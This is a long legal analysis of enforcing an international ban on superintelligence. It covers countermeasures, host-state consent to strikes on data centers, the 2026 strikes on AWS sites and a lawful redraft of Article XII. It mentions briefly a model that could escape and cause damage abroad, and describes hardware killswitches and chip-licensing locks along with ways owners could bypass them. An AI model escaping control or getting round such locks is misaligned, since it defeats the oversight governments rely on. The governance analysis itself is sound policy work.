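President Donald Trump told other leaders at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would not allow regulation that would "control and stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI generally. News reports differ on a legally important word. In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, he opposes any form of "robust regulation", which could mean domestic rules. In Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he opposes "globalist regulation", which more clearly means international rules.

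The statement meets some of the conditions for persistent objection because Trump made it early and to other governments. It also fits earlier American positions. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

The objection is weakest on clarity, because Trump opposed regulation as a policy and did not reject a particular legal rule. He also said that AI has some "bad elements" that need careful management, so a later government could argue that the United States had never opposed a narrow ban on uncontrollable systems. The International Law Commission gives casual statements less weight than considered ones. A written declaration that the United States would not accept a customary ban on superintelligence would protect it much better.

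China has not made a comparable objection. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, at the same summit, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. His support for that broad aim leaves open whether China would accept limits on its own training runs. China's failure to sign the Paris Call proves little either way, since states need not explain why they stay out of a voluntary declaration.

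For now, the United States hardly needs the exemption, because its opposition, along with that of any other leading AI state, would more likely keep a customary ban from forming at all. No state outside the treaty would then be bound, including smaller holdouts that had never objected.

### Why a breach of custom would still not permit a strike

If a customary ban did form, and a holdout that had never objected was plainly building superintelligence, the holdout would be breaking the law, but bombing its data center would still be unlawful. Other states could demand that it stop and could take countermeasures, but under Article 50 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures may not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force.

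The ICJ applied a similar principle in *Corfu Channel* (1949). Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors in October 1946. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. But the court also held that Albania's breach did not justify the Royal Navy's sweep of the channel three weeks later, which violated Albania's sovereignty because Britain had no permission to carry it out.

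Members of an AI treaty could also use *Corfu Channel* to argue against a holdout without proving a new customary ban. The court relied on an existing duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A holdout is already bound by that duty and can no longer escape it by objecting. It is uncertain whether the duty covers a training run that has not yet hurt anyone, but it might at least require precautions against a model that could escape and cause damage abroad. A breach would again justify claims and countermeasures but not the use of force.

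Judge Bruno Simma argued in a 2003 separate opinion that a state may sometimes use limited force in response to hostile force that falls short of an armed attack. Even if he is right, the holdout has to use force first, so his argument would not justify attacking it for training a model, because training is not a use of force.

Article XII itself could not become custom, even if the ban on superintelligence did. Under Conclusion 14 of the Commission's 2022 work, a customary rule cannot come into existence if it conflicts with a peremptory norm.

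### Who may take countermeasures

Normally only an injured state may take countermeasures, and a training run that has harmed nobody has no obvious victim. Article 48 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles partly solves this problem by letting any state demand that the responsible state stop a breach and promise not to repeat it, if the duty breached is owed to the international community as a whole. A ban meant to protect all of humanity would probably create such a duty.

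The law is less settled on whether any state may go further and take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves the right of states that are not injured to take "lawful measures". The Commission chose that phrase in 2001 because it found too little state practice to decide whether such measures include countermeasures. Practice has grown since then, notably when Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Governments still disagree about whether states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures against cyber operations. In 2019 Estonia supported such countermeasures, while France said international law did not allow them.

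Members of an AI treaty have a way around this uncertainty. Under Article 42, a breach injures every state owed the duty if it radically changes the position of all the others in continuing to perform it. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example, since each party disarms only because the rest do. A ban on superintelligence is similar, because one state's project would undermine every other state's reason for holding back. If a court agreed, each state observing the ban could take countermeasures in its own right.

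Countermeasures would have to be proportionate, stop once the holdout complied, and as far as possible let the state taking them resume the duties it had suspended. That state must first call on the holdout to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. If the holdout turns out not to have breached any obligation, the state that took the countermeasures is in breach.

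| Measure against a holdout in breach of a customary ban | Lawful as a countermeasure? |
| --- | --- |
| Suspending landing rights under an aviation treaty | Yes, if proportionate |
| Freezing the government's assets abroad | Probably, though immunity for state property complicates it |
| Pausing the training run by a cyber operation that does no lasting damage | Possibly, if the operation stays below the threshold of force |
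| Destroying the chips by a cyber operation | No, because this is probably force |
| Bombing or seizing the data center | No |

The cyber pause is the most useful of these against a training run two weeks from completion, since sanctions rarely work that fast. Its legality is also the least certain, because governments disagree about when an operation that only disables computers counts as force. Deleting the model would be harder to justify than interrupting its training, because the holdout could not recover the model after agreeing to comply.

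## Checking whether a host state can agree to a strike on a private data center

Countermeasures are of little use when a company rather than a government is breaking the limits and the host government also wants the violation stopped. If that government requests or agrees to another state's strike on the data center, the strike generally falls outside the ban on force. The company's consent is not required, because Article 2(4) protects states rather than businesses. The remaining questions are whether the government really agreed, what it agreed to, and which other rules still apply.

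### Nigeria's approval of American strikes

On 25 December 2025 a US Navy ship in the Gulf of Guinea fired more than a dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at two Islamic State camps in northwestern Nigeria. allAfrica's *Tinubu Approved U.S. Airstrikes On Terrorists in Sokoto but Gave Conditions* (2025) reports that Nigeria's foreign minister, Yusuf Tuggar, had spent 19 minutes on the phone with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. President Bola Tinubu then approved the operation, and Tuggar called Rubio again five minutes before the launch. Nigeria also supplied intelligence. This is close to the strongest form of consent a state can give, since the head of state approved a specific operation shortly beforehand and his government confirmed it publicly the next day.

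Tinubu consented on the condition that both governments make clear that the operation was joint and targeted no religion. President Donald Trump's announcement left out Nigeria's role and said the militants had been killing mainly Christians. The announcement probably did not invalidate the consent, because the condition concerned how the governments described the strike rather than what the United States could hit. If the missiles had struck a third camp that Tinubu had not approved, or had come a month later, the consent would not have covered them.

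It is less clear how freely Nigeria agreed. Trump had threatened to act alone, and *US strikes Islamic State in Nigeria* (Ezeamalu, Ali and Psaledakis) reports that Nigeria may have averted this by cooperating. Consent given only to avoid an unlawful attack is not valid. Tuggar said Nigeria had been calling for this kind of collaboration, which counts against coercion.

### Secret consent in Pakistan and Yemen

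American drones struck Pakistan more than 400 times between 2004 and 2018, while Pakistani governments condemned the strikes in public. Pervez Musharraf, the president until 2008, later admitted that he had approved a few, on condition that the target was isolated and civilians were not at risk. By 2012 the evidence of consent was much weaker. Pakistan's parliament demanded an end to the strikes that April. American officials later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the CIA sent Pakistan's intelligence service a monthly fax outlining the areas where it planned to strike. Pakistan did not reply but kept clearing the airspace, and the US government took this as tacit consent.

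Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, also hid his consent. In January 2010 he told an American general that Yemen would keep saying the bombs were its own, according to a US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published later that year. His successor, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, said openly in 2012 that he personally approved every strike.

International law does not clearly forbid secret consent, and Saleh's words would have been good evidence if Yemen had later sued. But the state that relies on consent has to prove it, and a government's failure to answer a fax proves very little when that government objects in public. The Institut de Droit International's nonbinding 2011 resolution on military assistance would require states to notify the UN secretary-general of any request that leads to such assistance. Secrecy would be impractical for a strike on a data center anyway, because the center's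 customers would notice within minutes and Article XII of the AI drafts requires the attacker to publish a statement.

### When two governments claim to speak for the state

Rival governments of the host state may disagree about the strike. In March 2015 Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi asked Gulf states to intervene in Yemen against the Houthis, a rebel movement that had taken the capital and forced him to flee. He controlled little territory, but the UN Security Council backed his claim to be president the following month, and few governments disputed his right to ask. A year earlier, Russia had shown the Council a letter in which Viktor Yanukovych asked for Russian troops in Ukraine. The letter persuaded almost nobody, because he had left the country, Ukraine's parliament had voted to remove him, and most governments dealt with his successors.

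Recognition by other states seems to matter more than control of territory, though lawyers disagree about how far it can make up for lacking control. Some think neither side in a civil war can validly invite foreign forces. If one claimant wanted the data center bombed and a rival held the city where it stood, a cautious treaty member would not act without the Security Council's authorization.

### Boarding ships under agreed procedures

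Shiprider agreements show how a government can use foreign help without giving up control of it. Since the 1990s the United States has signed them with Caribbean and Pacific states that have long coasts and few patrol boats. An officer from the host state, the shiprider, travels on a US Coast Guard ship with a mostly American crew. When the ship meets a suspect vessel in the host's waters, the officer authorizes the boarding and enforces the host's law.

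A related set of agreements covers ships that may be carrying weapons of mass destruction in international waters. Under the 2004 agreement with Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships, the United States asks Liberia for permission to board. If Liberia acknowledges the request but doesn't answer it within two hours, the United States may assume permission. Liberia could accept this because a boarding is limited, and a mistaken one can be resolved with an apology. The same rule would be dangerous for a missile strike because a missed message could lead to deaths.

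International law limits the use of force even in law enforcement at sea. In the *M/V Saiga* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that Guinea had used excessive force when a patrol boat fired live ammunition at a slow, unarmed tanker to arrest it.

### What the host's consent does not cure

A host government can waive its sovereignty but not the human rights of the people inside the building. If it could not lawfully bomb the site itself, it cannot lawfully invite someone else to do so. The European Court of Human Rights applied this principle in *El-Masri v. Macedonia* (2012). Macedonian officials had handed a German citizen to a CIA team at Skopje airport, and the court held Macedonia responsible for the team's mistreatment of him there.

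The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, forbids arbitrary killing. In ordinary policing, officers may intentionally use lethal force only when they cannot otherwise protect life. The law of armed conflict is more permissive, which is why Nigeria could agree to missile strikes on militants it was already fighting. A company that ignores a training limit is not an armed group and its engineers are not fighters, so the stricter policing rule applies to them.

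To justify the strike as a defense against superintelligence's threat to everyone's life, the government would have to convince a court that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work. A government that controls the area can usually send police or cut off the electricity. The case for a strike is stronger if armed guards hold the site and the training run is hours from completion, but the government would still have to try to get people out first.

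The Covenant does not protect property, but regional human rights treaties in Europe, Africa and the Americas do. These treaties generally let a state take or restrict property under a law that serves the public interest. A host state could therefore probably close the data center, and perhaps destroy its chips, if its legislation allowed this and gave the owner a way to challenge the decision.

The foreign state may be harder to hold to these rules than the host state. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. If a court agreed, the victims might have a claim under the Covenant only against the host state.

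### Whether the host's own law matters

If the host's constitution forbids the government from destroying private property without a court order, but its president agrees to the strike anyway, the attacker can probably rely on that agreement. International law generally lets one state take another's promise at face value, and a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty.

Deeks (2013), in *Consent to the Use of Force and International Law Supremacy*, argues that this rule lets governments evade their own citizens' rights. In one hypothetical case, Pakistan asks the United States to carry out drone strikes on a group that Pakistan has treated as a police matter. Pakistan apparently could not lawfully use military force against the group, but its consent would seem to let the United States do so. Deeks compares consent to a transfer of property, where nobody can give away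 what they do not have.

Deeks therefore proposes a "duty to inquire". Before relying on consent alone, the acting state would have to ask how the host classifies the situation and whether the host could lawfully take the same action. It could accept any reasonable answer. The acting state could use more firepower than the host possesses, but not a different kind of force, such as military force where the host could use only police powers. If it failed to ask and the operation broke the host's law, the consent would no longer be a defense. Deeks concedes that the inquiry would take time and might offend the host. It would also make it harder for the states that protect rights best to get foreign help, since their laws are the most likely to restrict the operation.

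The legal blog Opinio Juris published two replies. *International Versus Domestic Law* (2013) objects that the problem lies in domestic law, which lets an official bind the state to something its own rules forbid, and should be fixed there. It also warns that if states had a duty to inquire, they might stop asking for consent and stretch the law of self-defense instead. *Consent to the Use of Force, Jus Cogens, and Manifest Violations* (2013) adds that the Vienna Convention contains a closed list of grounds for invalidating consent to a treaty. One covers manifest breaches of important domestic rules on who may conclude treaties, but none covers breaches of rights such as property. The second reply would rely on peremptory norms for the worst cases, such as consent to torture, and expects governments to give little support to either approach.

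Deeks's proposal is not current law, and the worry about self-defense is serious. But for a data center the inquiry would take little extra effort, because the attacker would need the host's help anyway to learn who was in the building and what ran on its machines, and could ask about the law in the same conversation. The attacker might also learn that the police already had the power to close the site.

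### What Iran's strikes did to Amazon's data centers

The best evidence of what such a strike does comes from Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, which neither host government had agreed to. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water from the firefighting caused further damage.

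Amazon groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three separate zones that can take over from one another. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* in Tom's Hardware. People there lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* in Tech Policy Press reports that many of the affected businesses had no real presence in the Middle East and did not know their computing ran through it.

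In September Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the backup system was designed to withstand.

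Most customers nevertheless recovered by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions. This weakens the case for Protective Actions, because an AI company could also keep copies of a partly trained model in another country and resume training there. Bombing its chips would cost the company money and delay the project, but might not stop it.

The strikes also show how hard it is to separate military from civilian computing. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the sites supported the American military, but nobody has publicly shown that they did. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the attacks likely war crimes. When a site serves both armed forces and civilians, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would also weigh the loss of the civilian servers, according to Just Security's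 *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. In peacetime there would be no military target to weigh that loss against, so a strike would be even harder to justify.

### Foreign owners, customers and staff

If the host state consents, a strike on a foreign company's data center would not normally be a use of force against the company's home country. This follows from the reasoning in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), where the ICJ held that an attack on an American-owned tanker was not in itself an attack on the United States, because the ship did not fly the American flag.

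The data center's owner could still make the host state pay compensation. Many investment treaties require governments to protect foreign companies' property and let the companies bring claims to arbitration. In 1987 Sri Lankan forces destroyed a shrimp farm, partly owned by a Hong Kong company, during an operation against rebels. The company won $460,000 in *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990) because the government had not first tried peaceful measures, such as having suspect staff removed. A host that called in airstrikes before sending inspectors would face a similar argument, and it could owe much more because a modern data center costs far more than a shrimp farm.

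Customers usually have weaker claims because most have only a contract with the operator. Foreign governments are an exception. Estonia keeps copies of vital state records in a data center in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the premises protection similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg could not waive that protection by agreeing to a strike on the building.

A cluster built only for AI training would run fewer essential services than one of Amazon's general-purpose sites, but it would still have technicians and guards on duty around the clock. The host state could warn them and clear the building, but if its police can do that, they can probably also shut the cluster down.

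### Letting the host seize the site

The host could instead send its own police and ask foreign engineers to help them. On 1 March the Emirati authorities cut power to a cluster of Amazon data centers because of a fire, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Backup generators could keep a data center running after it lost grid power, but only until the police switched them off or the fuel ran out.

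In 1994, Kazakhstan's government invited a team of about thirty Americans to help it dispose of about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium left over from the Soviet Union. The team spent several weeks packing the material at a factory for shipment to Tennessee. An AI company might not cooperate as the factory's managers did, but the police could deal with any resistance before foreign engineers arrived.

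| | Foreign airstrike | Seizure by the host with foreign engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on force | No breach if the host validly consents | Not engaged, because the host enforces its own law |
| Risk to staff | High unless the host clears the building | Low unless the company resists |
| Other customers | May lose services and data | Engineers can try to keep their machines running |
| Copies of the model | May survive elsewhere | Investigators can look for them in the company's records |
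| If the suspicion was wrong | The host may owe the cost of the site | The host can return the site, and may owe compensation |

Seizure is slower than a strike, and a company with a few hours' warning might copy the model abroad or finish the run. Local officials might tip it off. Foreign engineers could reduce that risk by pausing the machines remotely, with the host's permission, just before the police go in.

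### Test case 4: the company that objects

In test case 4, the host government agrees to let a foreign state destroy a company's data center, which is two weeks from reaching the training limit. If the government is the recognized one and has freely approved this operation against this site, the strike does not breach the ban on force, even if the company objects. The attacker does not need to rely on Article XII, and the answer would be the same if neither state had joined the treaty.

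Bombing the site would still probably be unlawful, because the host's police have two weeks in which they could close the site without killing anyone. The host could more easily defend letting foreign specialists destroy the chips after the police had emptied and secured the building, provided its own law allowed this and it compensated the owner where required. An airstrike might become lawful if the company's guards held off the police and the danger was immediate, but by then the company would be more like an armed group.

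If the host withdrew its agreement, the attacker would be in the same position as in test case 1 or 3. Some states claim a right to act against armed groups that the host is unwilling or unable to stop. That claim is contested and, as Terranova explains in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, rests on self-defense.

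## Writing an enforcement clause that would be lawful

Much of Article XII of the AI drafts could be kept in a lawful treaty, because only some of its nine paragraphs depend on permission to use force. The rest set limits and procedures that would work just as well for peaceful measures.

### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

| Paragraph | Verdict | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Danger of superintelligence; pre-emptive self-defense | Narrow | Keep the statement of danger, which could help the Security Council find a threat to the peace. Cut the claim about pre-emption, because members cannot widen Article 51 of the Charter. |
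| 2. Any member may act, against members or outsiders | Narrow | Require a council finding first, limit members to peaceful measures and drop "or a non-Party". |
| 3. Sabotage, seizure and military action | Must go | Replace it with a closed list of peaceful measures. |
| 4. Limiting harm to civilians | Narrow | Apply it to cutoffs of chips and cloud computing, without the exception for "mission requirements". |
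| 5. No pretexts, no permanent occupation | Narrow | Keep the ban on other motives. Forbid any military presence without the host's current consent. |
| 6. Public statement | Can stay | Publish it when the measure begins. |
| 7. When the action must end | Can stay | None. |
| 8. No retaliation | Narrow | Cover only lawful peaceful measures, and make an exception for Security Council orders. |
| 9. Review by the Executive Council | Can stay | Add a decision before the measure begins. |

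*Article XII* in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also requires the council to report each review to a conference of all members. This requirement is worth keeping because it gives states without a council seat a chance to object.

Articles I, XI and XV(4) also need changes. Article XI lets the council recommend Protective Actions, and Article XV(4) keeps former members exposed to them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article I does not oblige members to enforce the ban against outsiders. It does forbid them to impede "reasonable measures", and changing that phrase to "lawful measures" would stop anyone from reading the article as a duty to help with a bombing. If a drafter fixed only Article XII, a member could still argue that the treaty authorizes force and is therefore void as a whole under Article 44(5) of the Vienna Convention.

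### A model redraft

The model text below is an illustration written for this reference, not a proposal from any government or organization.

> **Article XII: Responses to violations**
>
> 1. The Parties recognize that the development of artificial superintelligence anywhere may threaten international peace and security.
> 2. The Executive Council shall decide within 72 hours of a complaint whether a Party has violated Articles IV to VIII. The Party concerned may answer the evidence but may not vote.
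> 3. If the Council finds a violation, the Parties may (a) suspend supplies of chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing to that Party; (b) restrict trade, finance and travel; and (c) withhold operating licenses for chips that the Party placed under the licensing annex.
> 4. A Party may take measures against a State that is not a Party only if international law would permit them without this Agreement.
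> 5. The Council shall refer any continuing violation or urgent danger to the United Nations Security Council. Any Party may also do so.
> 6. A Party may ask others to help it close a site on its territory. Each operation requires that Party's separate written consent, which it may withdraw at any time.
> 7. Measures shall spare essential services as far as possible and shall end once the Council verifies compliance.
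> 8. Nothing in this Agreement authorizes the threat or use of force, or affects rights and obligations under the Charter of the United Nations.

Paragraph 8 is the most important for the treaty's validity. It leaves the Charter's right of self-defense unchanged, so a member can still defend itself if another state attacks it. Paragraph 6 requires consent to a specific operation, which nearly every specialist accepts as valid, instead of relying on consent given years earlier.

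Paragraph 2 would be the hardest to negotiate. With the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, it would let the main rival of the United States or China judge that country alone, and neither government would sign that. The rule would work better with the fifteen-seat council in the Yudkowsky and Soares draft. If the two countries insisted on a veto, the drafter could at least let the treaty's technical body publish its evidence and send it to the Security Council without their permission.

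Members could also agree in the withdrawal article to admit inspectors for a fixed period after they leave, such as five years. That would replace Article XV(4) with a duty that can plausibly outlast membership.

### Tools that need no permission to use force

| Tool | Whose consent it rests on | Speed | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off chips and cloud computing | The suppliers' governments, which act at home | Hours for cloud access; months or more for chips | The target uses chips it already has |
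| Sanctions | The states imposing them | Weeks to years | The target endures them, as North Korea did |
| Challenge inspection | The inspected member, by treaty and again at the gate | 24 hours after the council approves it | The host refuses entry, or a council member blocks the request |
| Seizure by the host | The host state, under its own law | Hours to days | The host runs the project, or an official warns the company |
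| Hardware switches | The state whose chips carry them | Seconds to days | The owner bypasses the switch |
| Siting clusters in third countries | The owner's state and the siting state | Hours to days | The siting state refuses to act, or comes under attack |

Cloud access is the quickest of these to cut off without acting abroad. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models that month and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. Those measures concerned access to finished models, but a government with that much influence over its companies could probably also make them stop renting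 chips to a foreign customer. Cutting off cloud access would not affect the 2,000 H100s in the test cases if the host already owned them.

If members also want to suspend an obligation they owe the target under another treaty, they must rely on either the target's agreement in the AI treaty or the law of countermeasures.

Advance consent raises fewer problems for inspections than for strikes. A member that refuses inspectors breaches its treaty obligation, and the other members can respond with sanctions, but no one may enter by force. Scher and colleagues allow up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, by inspectors whom both the inspected state and the requesting state have approved. To prevent a suspected violator from rejecting inspectors until a training run finishes, the technical body would keep lists of inspectors approved in advance.

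Twenty inspections is a lot to ask. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that most needed inspectors. Daley argues that AI verification has the same difficulty, because the access that reassures a rival also shows it valuable secrets. In Daley's hypothetical US–China agreement, the two sides agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. An AI treaty could do the same for every measure in the table.

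Seizure by the host depends on officials who are willing and able to enforce the treaty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how treaties might fail inside a country, warns that regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce even national law. It also gives a more hopeful example from China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies. Inspectors based permanently at large data centers could similarly notice if the local police kept postponing a raid. None of this helps in test case 1, where the government itself runs the project.

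### Hardware switches and clusters abroad

Scher and colleagues suggest killswitches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters. They also suggest a licensing system, in which new chips would contain locks that stop them from working without regular approval from several states.

Using a killswitch over the other state's objection would be remote sabotage of its equipment, and on that scale probably force. A state that withholds a license takes no action on foreign soil. It declines to provide something, much as it might decline to sell spare parts, and the owner knew when it installed the chips that their licenses would need renewal. Nobody has tested this distinction in court, but a drafter should prefer licenses that pause a chip and let it restart later.

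To stop a forbidden run, a license must expire before the run finishes. The 2,000-chip cluster in the test cases could start and finish such a run under a single 30-day license, but a one-day license would expire in time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need a license that expired within an hour or two. With licenses that short, a broken connection or a clerical mistake could shut down a hospital's computers, and a government might threaten to withhold approvals in a trade dispute. Requiring several states to refuse before a license lapses would reduce that danger, but it would also let a violator's ally keep the chips running.

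These controls are also not ready. Scher and colleagues write that current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit, and that owners could decline to update a chip's software. Chips already in use have no such locks. Scher and colleagues expect that, until the technology matures, inspectors would have to stay on site continuously or the chips would have to be switched off.

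Placing chip clusters in third countries needs no new technology. If a Chinese company's chips were in Singapore, for example, Singapore could seize them under its own law after China left the treaty. The siting agreement would have to waive immunity for any government-owned chips, because state property used for public purposes is normally protected from seizure. It should also specify whether the company gets compensation, since otherwise the company might bring a claim under an investment treaty.

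The state hosting the hardware must be willing to act against a powerful customer and able to protect the site while it does so. The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers, which UNIDIR studied, show that a commercial site can become a target in a war between other states. The United States and China might refuse to keep their best hardware where another government could take it. Smaller countries that want access to chips may have less choice, so this tool could bind only them.

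### What lawyers proposed for AI agreements in 2026

Much of the legal writing in 2026 was about verification and institutions. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If both claims are right, the two countries would have less need for a force clause, since each could check the other and neither would gain by cheating.

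Koh and Walton argue that technology leaders' own warnings show an urgent need for international legal efforts to regulate AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that states should govern AI as they have governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases.

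A post on Völkerrechtsblog builds on a Chinese initiative of July 2025 and proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A treaty would give it authority to harmonize safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology. Technology transfer could serve as an enforcement tool, because members could withhold the technology from a violator. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) starts with a more basic question, whether international law should govern AI at all.

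*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build their AI agents to follow instructions except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. If such agents ran a government's data centers, they would immediately refuse to start a forbidden training run, without anyone having to discover it first. The state would consent to this by choosing to deploy them. A state could cheat by using a different agent or human engineers. The proposal also focuses on agents that states deploy, so it would not by itself restrain the company in test case 4.

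### Three ways to handle force

A treaty could say nothing about force, as many similar agreements do. This would not conflict with the Charter, and members would keep whatever right of self-defense they already have. But they would have no agreed route to the Security Council, and they may be unsure of one another's intentions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game-theory model in which the United States and China would both do better by cooperating, yet each chooses sabotage in a single round. The single-round game leaves out that real governments meet repeatedly and can inspect each other. Still, a treaty that avoids the subject of force would not remove the temptation to sabotage.

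The model redraft takes the second course, an express clause that is subject to the Charter and refers serious cases to the Security Council. Any UN member can already bring a dangerous situation to the Council, but the clause adds a duty to do so and provides evidence from the treaty's inspectors. If a permanent member used its veto, the treaty's members could take only peaceful measures.

A third possibility is to put the authorization of force in a separate protocol that only willing states ratify. Scher and colleagues expect different agreements to cover different parts of their plan. If the protocol were void, the training limits and inspections could survive because they would be in the main treaty.

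The treaty and its protocol would have to be genuinely separate. The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty includes an agreement set out in "two or more related instruments", so a court might treat the two as a single treaty. To reduce that risk, the main treaty should work without the protocol and not refer to it, and states should be able to join the main treaty alone. Governments should also avoid saying that they accepted the limits only because the protocol existed.

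Even a protocol kept well separate from the main treaty could not make an unlawful strike lawful. If it repeated Article XII, it would protect the main treaty but give its own members nothing they could safely use. A protocol would be more useful if it organized lawful force. It could, for example, commit members to supply aircraft or engineers for an operation the Security Council had authorized, or set out how a host government confirms its consent on the day of the operation. For the main treaty, the Charter-based clause seems the best of the three because it is the only one that sets out what members should do when peaceful measures fail.

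### Whether an explicit threat deters better

Scher and colleagues would probably find that clause too weak. They want a threat clear enough to deter even leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them and so have no reason of their own to hold back.

A government that knows exactly which training run would bring an attack is less likely to start one by mistake, but a treaty can make the limit clear without threatening an attack. Whether a violator fears an airstrike depends mostly on what it thinks the United States or China is able and willing to do, and a clause adds little to that. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates and examines Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's case for deterrence by sabotage. They expect great powers to attack a rival's project even without a treaty, and if they are right, the deterrent already exists.

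A clause that threatens unlawful force may also deter states from joining the treaty, and inspectors cannot enter countries that stay out. To join, a government would have to ask its parliament to let any other member decide to launch airstrikes on its cities. The Non-Aligned Movement's members, who have already condemned pre-emptive attack, would be especially reluctant.

The threat of force may itself breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. A general clause that names no target might not, but a statement invoking the clause against a particular government probably would, even though that is when the threat is supposed to deter. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. These measures would frighten a determined violator less, but members could pursue them openly without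 breaching the Charter.

Scher and colleagues' better argument for an explicit clause is that it lets them set limits on abuse, such as the ban on seizing territory. But a treaty can set such limits without authorizing force, just as the Geneva Conventions regulate the conduct of war without authorizing anyone to start one. The model redraft could therefore require any member that claims self-defense against an AI project to report to the Security Council at once, publish its evidence and withdraw its forces as soon as the danger ends. It could also state that these duties do not make the claim valid.
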